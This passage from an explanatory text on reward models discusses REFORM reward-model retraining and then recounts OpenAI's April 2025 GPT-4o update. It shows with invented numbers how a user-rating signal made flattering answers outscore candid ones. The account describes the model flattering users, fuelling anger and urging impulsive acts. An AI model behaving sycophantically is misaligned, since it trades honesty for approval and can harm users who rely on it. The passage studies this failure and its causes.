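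Training from scratch was essential. When the researchers instead continued training the existing BeaverTails reward model on only the new pairs, its accuracy fell to 51.51 per cent, barely better than guessing. Adding a penalty for changing the model's internal representations raised accuracy only to 52.32 per cent. As in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, training still required the old preferences as well as the new ones.

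People supplied the original preferences but did not judge the new answers. REFORM labels an answer good or bad according to which language model wrote it. Pathmanathan and Huang used Gemini and GPT-4 to assess how accurate these labels were on test examples. They avoided human labels because of the cost and say that developers could add another round of human labeling.

Human labels would catch an important kind of mistake. If the well-trained language model occasionally writes something harmful, the reward model correctly scores it low, but REFORM treats the low score as a failure and trains the next reward model to raise it. A person might also judge both shampoo answers to be poor. But even careful labelling would not help if people's preferences were flawed, since both the reward model and the language model that supplies the labels learn from them.

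### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

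OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI thought this signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes give better ratings to answers that agree with them. The company's early assessment was that the update's changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

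An added signal can make a flattering answer outscore a candid one even if the primary reward stays the same. Suppose the primary reward gives the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5, while the signal from user ratings gives them 0.5 and 0.9. The flattering answer then wins on the sum, by 1.4 to 1.3. As with a correction term, the larger margin decides the ranking (here 0.4 against 0.3), so the new signal can reverse a ranking even if it is right about most answers.

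These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's account gives no weights. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI said memory could make sycophancy worse in some cases. The account doesn't describe a test that removed only the user ratings, so it doesn't show how much of the problem the ratings caused. OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

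The checks before release failed for a related reason. OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users with good results, but those results included thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences between answers. If users reward flattery, a flattering model will do well on both the training signal and the test. The company's other automated evaluations also looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision.

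OpenAI then said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user ratings are good.
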